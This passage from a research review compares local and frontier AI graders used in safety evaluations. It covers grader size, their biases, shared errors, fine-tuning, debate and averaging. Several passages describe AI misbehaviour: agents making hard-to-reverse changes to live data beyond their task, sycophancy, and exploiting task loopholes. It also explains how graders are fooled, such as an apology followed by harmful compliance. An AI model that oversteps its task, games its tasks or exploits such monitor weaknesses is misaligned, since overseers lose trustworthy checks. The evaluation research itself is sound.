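The simplest method, putting the whole rubric into one prompt, was usually the best. The others had a model rewrite the rubric first, asked about each required item separately, split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or used software to search for a better prompt. The choice of method could matter more than the choice of model. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's average error was 10% of the scale with the plain rubric and 44% after a model had rewritten it.

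The report's largest gap between an open-weight grader and hosted ones is also on HarmBench. Prometheus, a 13B open-weight model trained specifically for grading, had an average error of 35% of the scale. Five hosted models using the plain rubric had errors 21 to 25 percentage points lower. They included GPT-4.1 but also three cheap models, so this result is weak evidence about frontier graders in particular. RAND attributes Prometheus's poor result to its old and weak base model, from the Llama 2 generation of 2023. The hosted models are now old too. The result is a reason to avoid old specialised graders, but it is a poor estimate of how far current open-weight models lag.

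Among the hosted models, size hardly mattered on HarmBench. GPT-4.1 mini's error was 11%, within the margin of error of GPT-4.1's 10%. Whether a response gives harmful help is often obvious from the response itself.

Grader size mattered more in biology. With the plain rubric, GPT-4.1's error on BioTAQ was 12%, GPT-4o mini's 18% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's 26%. RAND also asked three people with no more than introductory college biology to grade the same answers, and their error was 19%. Some questions have as many as 22 required items, and small models may struggle to track them all in one prompt. When RAND asked about each item separately, Haiku's error fell to 16% and GPT-4o mini's to 15%, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly to 14%. RAND therefore advises evaluators with small graders or long lists of criteria to consider this method, but to check it against the plain rubric first. Most of these differences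 are uncertain because there were only 48 answers.

TwistDNA shows a sharper drop in accuracy at the smallest model size. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both had errors of about 4%, but GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the family, had an error of 13%. RAND did not try Prometheus on this test. The transcripts can be tens of thousands of tokens long, and Prometheus can read only 4,096 tokens at a time.

RAND has not published BioTAQ or TwistDNA because the material could help someone do harm, but it graded both with hosted models, mainly through Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial clouds. Evaluators' own rules may let them use a commercial cloud for material that is too sensitive to publish, so they should check whether they need a local grader before accepting the loss of quality.

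### How small is too small?

A very small model may grade no better than chance. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, asked three small open-weight Qwen 3 models to pick the better of two answers. On safety questions, the 0.6B model was right 48% of the time, and extended reasoning did not help. The 1.7B model was right 72% of the time and the 4B model 84%.

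A detailed safety rubric, which spelled out what a proper refusal looks like, raised the 1.7B model to 84% and the 4B model to 95% but lowered the 0.6B model to 44%. A rubric can only help a model that can follow it. The 4B result shows that a small grader can trail any frontier grader by at most 5 points when the criteria are explicit and the texts are short.

But the threshold depends on the task. The same 4B-parameter Qwen 3 model had a recall of only 6% on ATBench. A good score on short comparisons is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model will handle agent transcripts.

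Other results suggest that several small models commonly used as graders fall below the threshold. Six of the seven open-weight models that *aipsy-judge* screened failed, some with a recall near zero. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three open-weight graders, Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 4B, on about 280,000 responses. Any two of them gave the same label only 36% to 53% of the time, while two coin tosses would agree half the time on a yes-or-no question. The paper used the majority vote as its result, which is risky with graders this uneven because two weak ones can outvote a good one. Llama-3.1-8B was close to chance on Peng and colleagues' research reports, where Qwen3.5-27B scored nearly 90.

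There is still little evidence on how a grader's size affects its performance. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) notes that few studies compare open-weight graders of different sizes, and these often use different tasks and prompts.

### Open and hidden failures

Small graders also miss more when a failure is subtle. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of responses to the same task, one with misbehaviour and one without. Some of the misbehaviour is obvious, such as complying with a harmful request or writing insecure code. Subtler cases include sycophancy, where a model drops a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one, and exploiting a loophole in the task instead of solving it.

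Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, missed 14% of the plain violations, 38% of the exploited loopholes and 49% of the sycophancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap hosted model, missed 6%, 21% and 24% respectively. Yang and colleagues mostly left out expensive graders, so the gap between Qwen3-14B and a frontier grader could be larger.

Some of this difference is leniency, since Qwen3-14B also raised slightly fewer false alarms than Gemini on the two subtler kinds of misbehaviour. If missed failures and false alarms count equally, Qwen3-14B trails Gemini by about 10 points on both plain violations and sycophancy. But missed failures usually matter more in a safety evaluation, because each one makes the model under test look safer than it is.

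The study also gives a rough check on whether cheap hosted models can stand in for local ones. GPT-4o mini missed 36% of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 32% of harmless responses. Qwen3-14B missed 30% and wrongly flagged 39%, so the two were about equally good. Apollo's results for small hosted models may therefore be a fair guide to how some local graders perform, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

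A good small open-weight model can probably judge whether a chatbot refused a harmful request, or whether a short answer meets a clear criterion, only a few points worse than a frontier model. The loss is largest, and the evidence for it strongest, on long agent transcripts. The evidence is weaker for specialist knowledge, where it comes from old models and few answers, and for subtle failures, where leniency explains some of the gap. Confidential transcripts often combine length, specialist knowledge and subtle failures, and some, like those from the Hugging Face attack, are far longer than anything in these tests.

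## Are frontier graders reliable enough to be the standard?

Calling a local grader "weaker" assumes that a frontier grader's verdicts are close to the truth. GPT-5.4 came close to human annotators on Peng and colleagues' single-requirement questions, but on ATBench it wrongly flagged 40% of the safe transcripts. Researchers have documented four kinds of fault in graders, and using a larger model clearly remedies only one of them.

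### Apologies and other surface features

Language models usually apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an apology suggests that a reply is safe. A grader that relies on this sign will misjudge the reply when a model apologises and then complies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 graders on replies to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and similar topics. In one example, a chatbot apologises that it cannot respond and then writes the ten conspiracy-theory tweets the user requested.

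The first test paired each reply with a copy that began with an apology. The two are equally safe, so the grader should call a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the grader called the apologetic copy safer, minus the share in which it called the original safer. The second test, which is closer to real use, compared replies from two models, added an apology to all of one model's replies, and measured how many percentage points that model's win rate rose.

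| Family (larger / smaller model) | Identical replies: larger | Identical replies: smaller | Different models: larger | Different models: smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B / 8B) | 66 | 48 | 6 | 12 |
| Command R (Plus / R) | −2 | −49 | 1 | −8 |
| Mistral (Large / 8x7B) | 39 | 40 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 3 (Sonnet / Haiku) | 46 | 67 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o (full / mini) | 83 | 76 | 13 | 12 |

In the more realistic test, the apology affected the larger model less than the smaller one in four of the five families. But the most easily fooled grader was GPT-4 Turbo, with scores of 97 and 15. Evaluators at the time often chose GPT-4 models because they were the most capable.

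Larger models also agreed more with human labels, though no grader's agreement exceeded about 71%. A grader's agreement with people did not predict whether an apology would sway it. Safe replies in ordinary test data often contain an apology, so a grader can match the human labels by treating an apology as a sign of safety.

Swapping the order of the two replies had an even larger effect in the second test, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Safety evaluators who score one transcript at a time avoid the order problem but not the apology problem. The models in this study are too old to show how large the apology problem is today, but an evaluator can easily measure it by adding an apology to some transcripts with confirmed failures and counting how many verdicts change.

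### Rewording the policy

A grader's verdict should depend on a safety policy's meaning, not its wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether this holds in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using up to 500 agent transcripts per grader. They had a model reword a policy by changing its grammar, substituting synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not") or moving its exceptions to the front. Three human annotators had to agree that each rewording kept the meaning.

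Graders sometimes change a verdict when they receive the same prompt again, so Weng and colleagues subtracted the rate of these changes from the rate of changes after a rewording. The difference, or excess, is the rate of changes explained by the wording.

| Grader | Changes on an identical prompt | Excess, all equivalent rewordings | Excess, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (frontier) | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
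| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |

The frontier grader does better here. Rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did. But this is only one frontier model, and the results depend on the policy. Among the cheaper graders, GPT-5.4 mini had the smallest increase in verdict changes from rewording, compared with rerunning, under this policy and the largest under a second one.

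Weng and colleagues still rate Sol as "fragile", because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases where the policy's meaning had stayed the same. The policy wording probably didn't cause this. In the main sample, half the cases with ambiguity labels were clear-cut and three of the five kinds of rewording kept the meaning, so about 30% of random changes would fall into this group. If Sol's cases had the same mix, its inconsistency is ordinary noise that affects clear cases about as often as ambiguous ones. This noise is still a fault, but grading each transcript several times and taking the majority verdict would reduce it.

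### Policies that differ from the model's training

Developers train their models to recognise what the developers consider unsafe, and a grader may keep applying that standard when an evaluator's policy sets a different one. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three small safety classifiers.

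The graders first classified user requests under a conventional safety policy. Leaving the policy out of the prompt hardly changed their accuracy, which suggests they were using their own standards. The graders then received two altered policies. Under one, every mention of self-harm counted as safe and every mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under the other, any mention of a sensitive topic counted as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support. More than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the graders changed only about 5% on average.

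The graders were able to apply the new rules. When the researchers presented the same policies as sorting requests into "category 1" and "category 2", without mentioning safety, the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts and became more accurate. An evaluator with an unusual policy could try the same neutral wording.

Being large does not guarantee that a grader will follow the policy it is given. One test used a deliberately absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most graders followed it perfectly, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a 3B model, got 15% to 45% of the verdicts wrong when the material was truly harmful and contained no ball sports. Two of the three safety classifiers also did poorly.

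Weng and colleagues' results seem more encouraging, but they tested a smaller change in policy. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, their graders changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. All 118 of Sol's changes were in that direction. The two policies covered the same risks and differed only in how serious a violation had to be. By contrast, one of Alloula and colleagues' policies changed which topics counted as unsafe, and the other made even neutral information about a sensitive topic unsafe. Graders may follow a moderate change in strictness more readily than a rule that contradicts what they learned in training.

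Graders were better at using new facts than at following new rules. When requests contained slang or events from after July 2024, briefly explaining the unfamiliar term raised the graders' average F1 score by 0.06. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The explanations brought some weaker models level with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Many confidential evaluations need rules that conflict with a grader's training. In a hacking exercise, the model is supposed to attack the target and may fail only if it attacks something else. In a test of hazardous biology, the grader has to give a dangerous answer a high score if it is correct. A frontier grader may also fail to return a verdict. Because of safety filtering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no usable answer on more than 10% of one dataset of harmful requests.

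### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's leniency toward text from its own model or model family. It is hard to measure because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the grader. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. The bias is the average rank the seven other graders gave an answer, minus the rank its own author gave it. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and its author ranks it second, the bias is three places.

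All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and the small open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest, at 0.32. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of 0.97. It ranked its own answer above 99% of its competitors, but most of that was deserved, since the other graders also considered its answers the best by far. Removing the scoring criteria left the average bias almost unchanged. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it slightly, so hiding the names does not remove the bias.

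The bias looks different in scores than in ranks. On a five-point scale, Sol gave its own answers 0.32 points more than the other graders did, Opus 5 gave 0.02 more, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave 0.75 less, although Terra had the second-largest bias in rank. Terra may grade all answers harshly, but its own less so. Safety evaluators usually score transcripts separately instead of ranking them, so a ranking bias of three places does not necessarily mean many missed failures. The doctors' review of the answers is also incomplete, so Ansari and colleagues cannot yet say whether the model or its competitors judged an answer more accurately.

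Familiarity is one likely cause of graders favoring models from their own family. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and text from a related model tends to be more predictable to it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four open-weight families, without letting any model grade its own output. Candidates received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the grader in their own family than from the other graders. Tokens in same-family text were about twice as probable to the grader, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61%. This is a correlation, so the real cause could be something else that related models share.

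Local graders therefore share this fault, but an evaluator can choose one from a family unrelated to the tested model. The fault is not universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT graders scored their own families higher, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong sign of self-preference among its frontier graders. This result is the closest to a safety evaluation, and it suggests the medical figures may overstate the problem in such evaluations.

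Self-preference, a grader's leniency towards its own outputs, matters most when only the developer's model is allowed to read the transcripts, because unrelated graders cannot be used to detect it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes it as a conflict of interest when a model's safety is graded by the model itself or a close relative. Comparisons between companies also become less reliable if each developer uses its own grader, since some graders favour themselves much more than others.

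GPT-5.6 Sol's charitable readings of the Hugging Face attack fit this pattern, but they could also come from a general leniency toward agents. An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations in advance by having the developer's grader and several unrelated graders score transcripts from the developer's public models, since those transcripts are usually not secret.

### What frontier graders do better

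Frontier graders still have advantages over small models. In Apollo Research's study of coding agents, they ranked transcripts better, and their scores were less scattered and closer to one another's. Lower scatter helps because an evaluator can correct a grader that is always one point too mild, but not one that is sometimes three points too mild and sometimes two points too harsh. For essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* found that 30 to 100 human-scored examples were enough to remove most of the error that can be corrected this way.

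However, a grader can be consistent and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two graders in commercial use that almost always repeated their verdicts but had a severe bias toward answers in a particular position. In a safety-grading example from Apollo, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent also ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference severity was 8 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, the two best graders by rank correlation, both gave it a 5 because the damage was recoverable. GPT-5.5 gave it a 7.

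Hosted frontier graders also change over time, which makes them harder to use as a standard. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that an upgrade within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. The provider withdrew access to another version during the study. An evaluator can keep an open-weight grader unchanged indefinitely.

### Agreement and shared errors

Agreement among several frontier graders from different companies is a good reason to treat their verdict as correct only if the graders make their mistakes independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested whether they do by having graders pick the better of two responses and calculating the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the graders always fail on the same items.

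A group of *n* graders with an average error correlation of *r* is worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent graders. On RewardBench, a general test of graders, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56. The three are therefore worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent graders.

| Graders | RewardBench: average accuracy | RewardBench: majority vote | PKU-SafeRLHF: average accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF: majority vote |
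|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93% | 71% | 68% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 71% | 65% | 69% |
| Both groups and three Gemini models | 78% | 92% | 67% | 71% |

The frontier graders do well on RewardBench, but most of their lead over small models disappears on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. The three graders' errors had a correlation of 0.60 there, and their majority vote was no better than that of five small models, each with at most about 9 billion parameters. The comparison used only 300 pairs, so the differences of two or three points between the majority votes mean little.

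Frontier and small graders made largely different mistakes on RewardBench, with an error correlation of 0.07. This is partly because the small models made so many mistakes. Even so, a decent local grader's verdict can add information that another frontier grader's would not.

Some of the frontier graders' shared errors may be errors in the labels. If people mislabelled a pair, every accurate grader would be marked wrong on it. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation barely moved, but they did this with the small open-weight graders, whose frequent mistakes would hide the effect. To settle this, an expert would have to reread the pairs on which all three frontier graders contradicted the label.

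Other studies have found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several graders with human ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the graders agreed more with one another than with the human raters. In the main comparison, agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 between graders and from 0.18 to 0.53 between graders and humans, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa for graded scales. More expensive models repeated the errors of cheaper models from the same provider, so a stronger model was a poor check on a weaker one.

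The human labels in that study were rough. Where several people had rated the same text, a single rater matched the others' average with a kappa of only 0.29 to 0.52. So the graders may have been about as good as an individual rater on some of the collections. The graders agreed closely with one another, which shows that they grade in a similar way, though it may not be the right way.

Checking a grader's answers for contradictions does not solve this problem. If a grader calls the same action both authorised and unauthorised, one of those answers must be wrong. But as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, when several models consistently make the same mistake, their answers don't contradict each other.

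### Comparing a local grader with experts

Agreement with a frontier grader measures how well a local grader imitates it. What this implies about the local grader's accuracy depends on how accurate the frontier grader is. Suppose the two agree on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts. On the other 10%, exactly one of them is right. If the frontier grader is 92% accurate, the local grader's accuracy is between 82% and 98%. If the frontier grader is 71% accurate, the range is 61% to 81%. In both cases, the local grader could be more accurate than the frontier grader. But when agreement is the standard, every failure that the local grader catches and the frontier grader misses counts as a local error.

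Imitating frontier graders is therefore an acceptable shortcut for short texts with explicit criteria, where people have already confirmed that those graders are accurate. For disputed safety judgements and long agent transcripts, the evaluator needs labels on a sample from experts who are allowed to read the confidential material. At least two experts should label each transcript independently, because their disagreements show how much accuracy to expect from a grader. A random sample will often contain too few failures to measure recall. If 2% of transcripts contain a failure, for example, a sample of 100 will include about two. The evaluator should add transcripts with confirmed or deliberately inserted failures, and report recall separately from the results on the random sample.

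## Can a local grader be made good enough?

An evaluator with enough hardware can now run a local grader about as capable as the best hosted models from a few months ago. An evaluator with less hardware can fine-tune a small model, ask it narrower questions, have copies of it debate, or combine several models. All of these have helped in tests, but most tests used chatbot replies, not the long agent transcripts on which small graders do worst.

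### Larger open-weight models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

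Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag on private tests is probably the better guide for confidential grading, because developers can't tune a model to secret transcripts the way they can to public tests.

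The lag also depends on the task. Amazon (2026) reports that on DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, Ergo 74.2 and the closed Claude Fable 5.2 75.2. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Kimi 13.1, while Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. The gap on long tasks suggests that local models may be poor at grading long transcripts, though doing a long task is not the same as judging a record of one.

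Still, both open-weight models beat Claude Opus 4.8 on both tests, and Opus 4.8 was one of the two best graders in Apollo Research's study of coding agents. So an evaluator can probably run a local grader that matches the frontier graders in the studies above, even if it falls short of today's frontier graders.

The best open-weight models need a lot of hardware. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (vLLM, 2026), from the makers of a widely used program for running models, recommends eight NVIDIA B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips for the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it should need similar hardware. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips, which together cost $64 an hour to rent. Two weeks of continuous use would cost about $21,500, but renting is only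 an option if the transcripts may go to the cloud company's machines.

Strong models also run on smaller machines. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (2026) describes running GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used after the attack, on two linked workstations. GLM-5.3 beat Opus 4.8 on both tests above. An evaluator with a good server can therefore run a strong model locally, but one with a single graphics card is still limited to weak ones. An evaluator whose rules exclude Chinese models has to accept a longer lag.

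### Fine-tuning a small grader

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. In *aipsy-judge*, Michael and Anastasia Keeman of Keido Labs used it to build a grader for psychological safety. They first had GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models write 3,000 replies in 20 scripted conversations. In these, a user moved towards a crisis, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot or a request for risky advice.

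The hosted models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each graded every reply. They scored it from 0 to 5 on six qualities, including empathy and crisis handling, and gave a yes-or-no judgment of whether there was a crisis. The composite score is a weighted average of the six scores.

The graders disagreed most about empathy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24. Gemini was the most lenient overall. In one conversation, a user was holding blades, and the chatbot replied warmly but offered no emergency resources and did not involve the parent who was present. Gemini gave this reply 5 out of 5 for both empathy and crisis handling, while a psychologist gave it 0 for empathy.

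The Keemans conclude that no single frontier model is reliable enough for this kind of grading. But GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are cheap models, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest graders.

The Keemans also say that Gemini favours itself, because it scored its own replies 0.99 points higher than the other two graders did. But the published averages imply that Gemini also scored the other models' replies about 0.56 points higher, which leaves only about 0.4 points of self-preference. With the same adjustment, Claude, which the Keemans describe as mildly self-critical, favours itself by nearly 0.8 points. Some of that could come from a ceiling effect, since graders have less room to disagree about very good replies.

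### Why six of seven open-weight graders failed

The Keemans gave seven open-weight models the same grading prompt, and six did not work as graders. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and Gemma 2 9B often broke the required output format, so software could read their scores for only 22%, 47% and 56% of the replies. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 followed the format but gave nearly everything a 4 or 5, and caught at most 2% of the failures. Only Gemma 4 26B used the lower end of the scale, and it caught 31% of the failures in the sample that the psychologist also rated. It uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, so it runs fast for its size.

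The Keemans argue that the graders failed because of their disposition rather than a lack of ability. In their view, ordinary chat training makes a model agreeable, while frontier developers also train their models to grade critically. Their best evidence is that Qwen3-14B did no better than Qwen3-8B, despite having nearly twice as many parameters.

Disposition may explain part of the gap, but the study does not show that it explains most. All six failed models are smaller than Gemma 4 26B, and three could not reliably produce the required format, which looks like a lack of ability. Qwen3-14B's composite scores had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with the hosted graders' average, whereas a grader that was merely generous would still tend to rank good replies above bad ones.

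The Keemans say the gap is fixable because fine-tuning can change a disposition. But they fine-tuned only Gemma 4 26B, the one model that already graded fairly well. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on the same examples would have been a much better test of their theory.

### Three attempts at training

To give Gemma better scores to imitate in training, the Keemans blended the three hosted graders' scores, using the psychologist's ratings as a guide and weighting the graders differently for each quality. For empathy, Claude counted for 60%, GPT for 25% and Gemini for 15%. They made the blend stricter than the psychologist on advice and on boundaries (whether the chatbot avoids encouraging dependence), because he acknowledged being lenient on both.

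Each of the roughly 2,767 training examples contained a conversation, the corrected scores and the reasoning that supported them. The Keemans used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training took 4.7 hours on one graphics card.

The first version caught more failures but usually left out the crisis answer, which came last in the output. Moving that answer earlier fixed the omission. The second version was too harsh on advice and boundaries, and its scores there tracked the target much less closely than the original model's.

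The Keemans traced this to repeating examples in the training data. Only about 17% of the replies were failures, so they had included each failure three times to give the model more practice. But 92% of the failures involved advice or boundaries, so the repetition raised boundary failures from 17% to 36% of the training examples and advice failures from 6% to 13%. As a result, the model learned to give low marks for these two qualities almost indiscriminately. For the third version, the Keemans repeated only the rarer kinds of failure.

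| Agreement with the target | Original Gemma | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (ICC) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Crisis answer (Cohen's kappa) | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Recall of failures | 22% | 40% | 37% | 49% |
| Boundary safety (ICC) | 0.78 | not given | 0.55 | 0.735 |
| Recall of failures | 22% | 40% | 37% | 49% |

Keido Labs released the third version. It needs about 27 gigabytes of memory and runs on a Mac with 48. A more heavily compressed copy left about 16% of its answers unfinished, so evaluators should test the exact copy they plan to use.

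### How good is the fine-tuned grader?

The third version is clearly closer to the target than the original Gemma, though slightly worse on advice and boundaries. It still catches only half of the failures, and the Keemans had aimed for 70%. It is less clear how much it improved against human judgement, because the target is the Keemans' own blend of three models' scores.

The Keemans say their grader is more faithful than any single hosted grader "by construction" of the target, but their figures don't support this. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had a composite ICC of about 0.82 with the target, compared with 0.75 for the fine-tuned grader. Both hosted graders had an unfair advantage because the target was made from their scores. That is a reason to drop the comparison, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned grader is more faithful.

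The scores in the table also cover all 3,000 replies, including those the model trained on. The Keemans did not train the model on the 173 replies they used to compare graders with the psychologist, but a fair test would also use new conversations, because all of the replies come from the same 20 scripts.

The grader's most impressive result is that it caught 92% of the crises in the target, but the target includes the hosted graders' mistakes. The psychologist saw a crisis in 12 of the 173 replies, and each hosted grader missed two or three of those 12. Detecting a crisis is also easier than judging the response to it. The fine-tuned grader missed 34 replies that handled a crisis badly, which the Keemans describe as about 5% of all failures. Since at most 31% of the failures involved anything besides advice and boundaries, those 34 are at least a sixth of the crisis-handling failures.

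The Keemans give the conversation about the blades as an example of their grader's success. It detected the crisis, called the reply "too soft" and scored the reply's crisis handling at 2.5. But their study counts only scores below 2.5 as crisis-handling failures, so the reply narrowly passed on that measure.

The human evidence comes from one psychologist, who works for the lab, helped design the test, and scored crisis handling in only about 11 replies. Keido Labs, which paid for the study, also has an interest in a good result because it publishes the grader, though it does report the regressions. The Keemans call their results directional and are running a study with several human raters. For now, their work is good evidence that fine-tuning can change how a small model grades, but weak evidence that the fine-tuned grader is accurate enough for a safety evaluation.

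### Narrower questions

The three hosted graders agreed much more on whether there was a crisis than on most of the scores. Alpha was 0.80 for the crisis question, 0.47 for advice safety and 0.24 for empathy. RAND found that small graders did better on biology answers when asked about one item at a time, which also supports using narrow questions.

But a narrower question may not be the one the evaluator needs answered. A human can use the crisis answer to choose which conversations to read, but not to judge whether the chatbot behaved badly in them. A small grader can probably detect whether an agent used a password that the user had not given it, but to cover every other kind of misconduct this way, the evaluator has to think of each one in advance.

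Even a very small model can learn to score one narrow trait. A researcher trained the open-weight Gemma 2 2B to give high scores to insecure code and low scores to secure code, then had it score answers to everyday safety questions from two copies of a larger model. One copy had been fine-tuned on secure code and the other on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave more widely. The 2B model scored the insecure-code copy's answers as slightly more misaligned, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not tell the two copies apart. However, Sonnet caught a type of security hole that the 2B model missed because its training examples didn't include it.

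An earlier 2B grader, trained on bad medical advice, seemed to work until the researcher checked it against a harmlessly fine-tuned model and found that it had learned to detect fine-tuning of any kind. Anyone who trains a narrow grader needs this sort of control, because the grader may pick up on any difference between its good and bad examples.

### Debate between copies of a small model

Debate can make a small grader more accurate without training. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on HAJailBench, a collection of 11,100 chatbot replies to harmful requests. Most of the requests used jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to break its safety rules. Human annotators scored every reply from 1 to 10.

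The method first filters out obvious refusals, picks five safety questions relevant to the case and removes irrelevant text from the reply. One copy of the model then argues that the reply is unsafe, while another defends it. They debate for up to three rounds and stop early if they agree. A third copy reads the debate and gives the final score.

| Grader | Method | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|
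| GPT-4o | One prompt | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | Three rounds of debate | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | One round of debate | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | No debate | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | No debate, filtering or other preparation | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | Three rounds of debate | 0.64 |
| ShieldGemma-9B (guard model) | Fine-tuned for safety | 0.35 |

Three rounds of debate closed about 86% of the gap between Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o, with the first round closing about two thirds. Fourth and fifth rounds slightly lowered the score. The 4B model with debate beat the 14B model without it, which makes debate attractive to an evaluator with little hardware.

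GPT-4o dates from 2024, however, so matching it does not make a grader competitive with current frontier models. The comparison also did not test GPT-4o with a debate of its own. But the labels may favour GPT-4o. Two more annotators reviewed a reply only if the scores from the first annotator, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model differed by more than two points, so mistakes that all three shared were not reviewed.

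Lin and colleagues also treat short replies containing words such as "sorry" as safe before any debate begins. A short reply that apologises and then gives a harmful answer could therefore be marked safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found the same weakness in graders.

Debate would take a lot of compute on agent transcripts. Three full rounds and a final verdict require seven calls to the model, and each call may need to consult the whole transcript. The copies also share biases, so a second opinion can make the result worse, as it did in the investigation at OpenAI. The defender must argue that the agent did nothing wrong, and if the model tends to be charitable, the copy that judges the debate may agree. Using a different model as the critic or judge might help.

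### The dispute over averaging

Researchers disagree about whether it is safer to average several graders' scores. According to the summary in *aipsy-judge*, the 2024 paper *Replacing Judges with Juries* argues that a panel of small models from different families evens out their individual biases. The Keemans reply that averaging is unsafe when one grader cannot detect serious failures.

Averaging several graders' scores reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose each grader's score is the true score plus a fixed bias and a random error. Averaging three graders cuts the variance of independent random errors to a third. If two graders are unbiased and the third is 1.5 points too lenient, the average is still 0.5 points too lenient. If all three are 1.5 points too lenient, the average is also 1.5 points too lenient.

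The Keemans' comparison with the psychologist shows both effects. The figures are ICCs, so higher is better.

| Quality | Replies rated | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling | about 11 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Empathy | 173 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Boundary safety | about 109 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
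| Advice safety | about 24 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional complexity | about 52 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

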